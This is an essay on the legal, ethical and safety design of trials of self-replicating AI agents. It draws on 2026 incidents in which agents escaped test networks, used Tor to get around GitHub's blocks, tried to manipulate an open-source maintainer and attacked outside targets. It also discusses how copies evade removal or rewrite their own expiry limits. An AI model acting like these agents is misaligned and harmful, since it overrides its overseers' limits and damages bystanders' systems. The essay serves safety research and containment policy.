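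A trial with consenting organisations could fill some of these gaps. Suppose 30 companies each let researchers place a harmless program on one of their servers at an unannounced time. At 15 companies the program behaves like a replica, running a large model and keeping a GPU busy. At the other 15 it behaves like an ordinary intruder's tool. If 12 companies in the first group and only 5 in the second find the program within a week, that would be fairly good evidence that replicas are easier to notice. A difference of 10 to 7 could easily be chance. The trial would measure how often staff detect a known number of targets without warning, and the program would not need to spread.

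In a full trial, with an agent that really replicates and defenders who try to evict it, there is a risk that the agent will leave the intended task. In the incidents, agents were most likely to do this when they couldn't solve the task. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident. AISI likewise suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards more drastic methods, though some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to succeed.

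If defenders keep removing an agent's copies from the test network, the agent has more reason to look for machines outside it. A defended test may therefore need stronger containment than an undefended test of the same agent.

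## Legal and ethical limits

An agent that breaks into a machine on a closed network is doing what its testers asked, but the same commands sent to a stranger's server may be part of a crime. The difference is authorisation, meaning permission from somebody entitled to give it. A containment failure can therefore be a legal problem as well as a technical one.

### What the law forbids

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's document site, the act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. It applies to almost any machine on the internet, including many in other countries. The act also penalises damage, which includes any impairment to the availability of a system, so a copy of an agent that ties up somebody's GPU could cause damage even if it deletes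 nothing.

Someone who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly causes damage faces up to five years in prison for a first offence if the damage affects ten or more computers in a year or losses reach $5,000. The maximum is ten years if the damage is also intentional. A replicating agent could reach ten computers quickly, since one copy becomes ten in about five hours with a 33% success rate, plenty of targets and no defenders. The victims' response costs count as losses, so 50 hours of a security team's work at $100 an hour would reach $5,000.

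Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to make a computer do anything in order to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Copying a file or running a program counts as access. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by somebody who intends to impair a computer, even temporarily, or is reckless about doing so. It also covers causing such an act, which could include setting an agent to work. The maximum sentence under section 3 is ten years in prison. For serious damage to things like energy supplies or health services, the maximum is 14 years, or life in the gravest cases.

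Both laws depend on what a person intended or knew, so it isn't obvious how they apply when an agent comes up with a break-in by itself. A tester who sends an agent against a stranger's server has the necessary intent, but one whose agent unexpectedly leaves a sealed network probably doesn't until they find out and leave it running. Since the incidents of July 2026, it has also been harder to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

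The CFAA has an exemption for authorised work by US law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, but none for research.

### Whose permission a tester needs

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, consent must come from someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide what happens on it. An employee who uses a server every day may not qualify. A tester who wants to attack a company's network therefore needs written permission from someone with authority over those particular systems.

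A customer who rents a server controls the software on it and can agree to have it attacked. But the cloud provider controls the physical machine and the network, and its terms may forbid malicious software even on a server the customer has rented. Online platforms also have terms, and GitHub confirmed to AISI that some of what AISI's agents did in July broke GitHub's terms of service.

In the United States, a tester who breaks such terms is more likely to lose an account than to be prosecuted. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), federal prosecutors will not pursue most cases in which somebody only exceeded a contractual limit. However, in its comments the department stressed the importance of technical barriers in deciding whether access went too far, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. A tester is therefore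 in a weaker position if the agent gets around a block, as AISI's agent did when it used Tor against GitHub's restrictions, than if it only ignores a clause in the terms.

A test can also fall under several countries' laws. The UK offences can apply if either the tester or the target computer is in the UK, so a tester in London who attacks a server in Finland may have to comply with both countries' laws.

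### The policy on good-faith research

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research. Under the department's definition, which Legal News reprints, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public, and the results must be used primarily to make that class of machines or services, or their users, safer.

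A replication trial on a stranger's server fits this definition badly. Its main purpose is to measure the agent, so the word "solely" is a problem. The researchers could reply that they are testing how well the network detects intruders, which is closer to the definition. But demonstrating a security flaw doesn't require installing a model and letting it spread, and it would be hard to argue that a program built to resist removal was designed to avoid harm.

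Even research that does fit has limited protection. All federal prosecutors have to follow the policy and consult the department's computer crime section before they charge anyone, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Issues New Policy on CFAA Prosecutions*. The policy doesn't bind state or foreign prosecutors. It also leaves civil liability unchanged, so a victim with $5,000 in losses from a violation could still sue, according to the JD Supra analysis. In a response reproduced by Dissent (2022) in *DOJ’s New CFAA Policy is a Good Start*, Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the policy as an important step but thought the act itself still needed major reform.

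The Department of Justice has archived its announcement and warns that the information may be outdated, so a tester would have to check the current rules before relying on the announcement.

### Four designs

The table applies these rules to the main ways of testing a replicating agent.

| Design | Who has to agree | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Closed range | The owner of the machines, and the cloud provider if the range is rented | The agent gets out |
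| Decoy network | The same people, plus the internet provider if the decoys are on the real internet | A captured copy attacks somebody else from the decoy |
| Rented machines on the public internet | The tester, as the customer, and every hosting company | The agent attacks a machine that the tester doesn't rent |
| Release onto other people's systems | The owner of every system the agent might reach | The first break-in without consent may already be an offence |

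A closed range is the simplest option legally. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the model's developer also has to agree to the test, especially if the test requires weaker safeguards.

The owner of a decoy machine on the public internet can watch what intruders do to it, subject to privacy law. If the owner lets a captured copy of an agent run and it attacks other machines, this could amount to causing an unauthorised act, because the owner knew what the program does and chose to leave it connected. Blocking all outgoing traffic prevents such attacks, but it also prevents the owner from learning whether the copy would have spread. Redirecting the copy's outgoing connections to more decoys recovers some of that information. Finding a stolen password in a decoy's logs does not give the owner the right to try it.

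The third design, which Air and colleagues used for their chain of copies, depends on the target addresses being correct. When a customer gives up a rented server, the hosting company may assign its address to someone else. An accurate target list could therefore send the agent to a stranger's server within days, so testers have to keep every address until the last copy has stopped.

The fourth design is lawful only if everyone whose systems the agent might reach has agreed. Getting everyone's agreement is practically impossible when the agent chooses its own targets, unless a technical barrier confines it to the systems of those who have agreed.

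### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm to show how poor security was on the early internet. According to the appeals court's 1991 opinion in *United States v. Morris*, he meant it to use little computing time and attract no attention. He gave it two limits. Before copying itself to a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there and, if so, normally did not install another. A copy also disappeared when its machine shut down, which typically happened every week or two.

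Morris expected that defenders might program their machines to report falsely that they already had a copy of the worm, so he had it copy itself anyway after every seventh such report. He underestimated how often the worm would check each machine. An infected machine checked 70 times a day would gain ten copies a day, or 70 in a week without a restart, and every extra copy would check more machines. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. The usual estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 machines, around a tenth of the internet, though that figure was partly guesswork.

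The Morris worm's limit on its own spread failed because Morris had weakened it to get around countermeasures he expected from defenders. A defended replication test has the same problem, since whatever helps an agent survive the blue team's defenses may also help it resist the researchers' attempts to stop it.

When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. The worm had clogged the network route, so the message arrived too late. A tester should be able to stop an agent without using the network it is on.

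A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause damage, but the court held that they only had to prove he meant to gain access without authorisation. He also argued that he had legitimate accounts on some of the computers. The court rejected this argument, partly because he had designed the worm to reach computers where he had no account. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

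Congress has since rewritten the offence so that penalties depend more on intent. But it is still a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and cause damage and loss, even if the damage is accidental. The Morris case is therefore a close precedent for a researcher who releases an agent and expects it to stay harmless. It is a weaker precedent for an escape from a closed range, because Morris meant his worm to enter other people's machines.

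### The Menlo Report

A lawful test can still be wrong. The best-known ethical guide for research on computer networks is the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the principles of medical and behavioural research and has four parts:

- **Respect for persons:** researchers should get informed consent, and consider people who are affected without being the subjects of the research.
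- **Beneficence:** they should assess the likely harms and benefits systematically, reduce the harms, and plan how to deal with any that occur.
- **Justice:** they should select subjects fairly and share out the burdens and benefits fairly.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** they should check the law, be open about methods and results, and answer for what they do.

One reason for a separate guide is that university ethics boards mostly review research on human subjects, and an experiment on computers may not count as that. A company or government laboratory may have no such board. But people depend on these computers, and a replicating agent could affect far more people than most psychology experiments do.

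### Bystanders who cannot consent

Researchers can't ask bystanders for consent beforehand if they don't know who the bystanders will be. US federal rules let ethics boards waive consent only if the risk is minimal and the research couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise. A survey that sends one harmless request to each internet address might qualify, but a program that takes over machines and copies itself would not, because its risk depends on what each machine is for, and the researchers may not find that out until the program is inside.

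The principle of justice is a further argument against random targets. An agent that looks for easy ways in will mostly find organisations with little money for security, such as small charities and schools. These organisations would bear most of the harm, while the results would be most useful to AI developers and large companies with staff to act on them.

The harm may also be hard to reverse. Suppose each live trial has a 1% chance of letting a copy escape, and R outside the test is 2. An escaped copy then has an even chance of starting a population that keeps growing, so twenty trials would have almost a 10% chance of causing at least one lasting outbreak. Both inputs are invented, and defenders' reactions to an outbreak might bring R down. But researchers can't know beforehand how dangerous an escape would be, because R outside the laboratory is what a live trial is supposed to measure.

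Guan and colleagues missed one agent when they stopped a run by hand. On the internet, the same small mistake could have left strangers to clean up after the agent.

### Defenders who are deceived

The main scientific reason for testing on a working organisation is to surprise its security staff, which requires deceiving them. The TIBER-EU tests of banks show that this can be acceptable when the firm has agreed and a small control team can halt the attack. The deception still burdens individual analysts, who may spend a weekend on an invented emergency or fear losing their jobs over a missed alert. They may also miss a real intruder while chasing the test agent.

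Most of the ethical problems with testing defenders unannounced can be managed. Staff can consent in general terms to occasional unannounced tests when they take the job. The researchers can pay for overtime, keep individual results from managers, and explain the test fully to the team soon afterwards. The control team should stop the test at once if a real attack begins.

The open-source maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to manipulate had not consented to this, even in general terms. Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub what had happened, and they worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. That was the right response, but an apology afterwards is not a substitute for consent. Such incidents may also make maintainers more suspicious of genuine newcomers who offer help.

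A covert test can deceive people other than its targets. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, writes that Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement, and that many experts assumed a foreign government was responsible. A covert live trial could cause the same mistake, so an authority such as the national cyber security agency should know about any live trial before it starts.

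Disclosure after an accident has so far depended largely on the tester's goodwill. According to Bailey, none of the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York would have required a report of the Hugging Face incident.

### Is any live trial justified?

The argument for live trials is that closed networks leave out much of what determines whether copies survive. Researchers can't easily imitate a cloud provider's fraud team, a tired analyst on a Sunday, or two companies that don't know they are investigating the same attack. If replicating agents are coming anyway, it may be better to learn how real defenders respond from a supervised trial than from a criminal's worm. Banks already let testers attack their live systems for similar reasons.

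Opponents of all live trials can cite the summer of 2026, when agents from three experienced organisations reached outsiders by accident. They can also argue that a trial's results may be out of date within months, because the next model will be better, while copies left behind by an accident could last longer. Attackers might also use live trials as cover by claiming to be researchers.

The case against releasing a working, replicating agent onto the systems of people who haven't agreed is much stronger. Such a release would be safest if tests on closed ranges had already shown that R is far below 1, even against weak defenders, but then there would be little left to learn. If those tests showed that R was above 1, developers and governments would already have good reason to act, and a release could start the outbreak they want to prevent.

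An absolute ban on live trials goes too far. Consenting companies could look for a harmless program that can't spread, which would still test unprepared staff without putting outsiders at much risk. Researchers could also send ordinary reports of a fictitious infection to cloud providers that have agreed to take part, and time their responses. These trials would measure many of the delays that cyber ranges leave out, and researchers could then add those delays to a test with a working agent on a closed network.

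A harder case in between is a test where an agent really replicates across the live systems of several consenting companies. This would give the best evidence, but it would depend on barriers holding against an agent with strong reasons to get past them, and the 2026 incidents are a poor precedent. A sensible condition would be that the same barriers first hold through several hundred runs on closed ranges.

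### What to publish

A defended test produces information that both attackers and defenders can use. If a report shows that analysts found most copies by noticing busy GPUs, companies will monitor their GPUs more closely, and anyone building a worm will limit how heavily it uses them. Defenders probably gain more from such general findings, because thousands of companies need them and a competent attacker could work out many of them alone.

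An attacker who downloads a working replication harness saves months of work, while most defenders need only to know what traces it leaves. Under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to supply a program or data while believing that somebody is likely to use it for a computer crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. If a researcher published a harness after warning in the same paper that criminals would want it, the warning could be used as evidence of that belief.

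Researchers could reasonably publish success rates, removal times and the defences that worked, while withholding the harness, the attack code and any changes that made the agent harder to detect. If the agent found new security holes, they should first tell the makers of the affected software and give them time to fix the holes. They should also clean the logs, which may contain working passwords.

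When developers keep test materials secret, outsiders can't repeat the tests to check the results. Developers could also exaggerate or play down a danger without much fear of contradiction. Giving the withheld material to a few outside evaluators would solve part of the problem.

Future models may also learn the test network's design from the published report and recognise the network when they are tested there. To make this less likely, researchers could describe the network in general terms and change its names, layout and security holes before each new series of runs.

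### Safeguards and their cost

Each safeguard makes a test less like a real attack in some respect.

| Safeguard | How it limits harm | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | The agent can connect only to approved machines | It can't choose freely, and refused connections suggest a test |
| Expiry dates | Every copy stops after a fixed time | Nobody sees how long the toughest copies would have lasted |
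| Inert payloads | A harmless program stands in for a working copy | The program can't spread, hide or adapt |
| Tested shutdown | Staff can stop everything at once | Very little, as long as they don't need it |
| Monitoring during the run | Somebody can stop an action that goes out of bounds | It may remove copies that the defenders should have had to find |
| No internet access by default | The agent can't reach strangers | It has no live searches, real services or unsuspecting people |

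An expiry date affects the results more when copies normally last longer. If defenders remove copies at a constant rate, after 2.3 hours on average, almost none will reach a 24-hour limit. If the average is a day, 37% will reach it. The researchers should record those copies as "still running at expiry", not as removed, or they will overestimate the defenders' speed.

The limit also has to be enforced somewhere the agent can't change it. A program that can rewrite its own code, as Guan and colleagues' worm could, could remove an expiry date stored in that code. It's safer for the host system to delete each virtual machine on schedule.

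Researchers can use working copies with a cap on their number, as a middle option between an inert program and an unrestricted agent. If the network limits each agent to starting three copies and stops replication after three generations, one original can produce at most 39 copies. That is enough for a small study of how copies react when defenders remove their neighbours, but not for one of large groups.

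Testers need to rehearse the shutdown procedure on harmless copies hidden around the network, including in backups and on machines that are switched off. If they plant 60 copies and the procedure stops them all, it could still miss up to about 5% of copies, at 95% confidence.

Speed matters in monitoring because an escaped copy can reproduce before anyone reacts. At the 33% rate, one copy has about a 36% chance of making another within an hour, but only a 4% chance within five minutes. AISI's shutdown in July took an hour, which would have been slow for a replicating agent. Software that cuts the connection automatically would react faster, but it would sometimes end a run unnecessarily.

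### New rules in October and November 2026

After its July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made three changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing. AISI now controls internet access more tightly, monitors evaluations as they run, and has reassessed how it designs tasks and their environments.

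The first change reverses AISI's earlier practice of giving agents open internet access in its cyber ranges so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had promised in its August incident report that staff would have to justify such access each time. Testers can recover much of the lost realism by putting the tools, manuals and published descriptions of security holes on a local server. But an agent that needs something they left out will do worse than it would outside the test network, so its measured success rate may be too low.

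The change to task design includes checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. In July, a faulty prompt led some agents to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the task. These checks do not make a test less realistic, but in a defended replication test, a good blue team may leave the agent no way to survive within the rules. Testers could give the agent a permitted way to end the run, such as reporting that it has no safe options left.

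CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will review the conditions for stopping outside tests of its models and how it handles testers' requests for internet access.

On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). The guidance is for organisations that test agents with access to tools, passwords or networks, or with their usual safeguards reduced. ASD advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, to give it few permissions and short-lived passwords that staff can quickly revoke, and to rehearse emergency shutdowns. It addresses the guidance mainly to the senior leaders who authorise such tests, which puts responsibility on people who can refuse a test.

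ASD also warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. The July incident only partly supports this warning, because AISI had switched off some safeguards and, as Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes, hadn't explicitly told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI's later replay is stronger evidence, because Claude Mythos 5 attacked as often when told that its target was real. A written instruction is still worth including, since it takes almost no effort and some models may follow it, but the network has to contain agents that ignore it.
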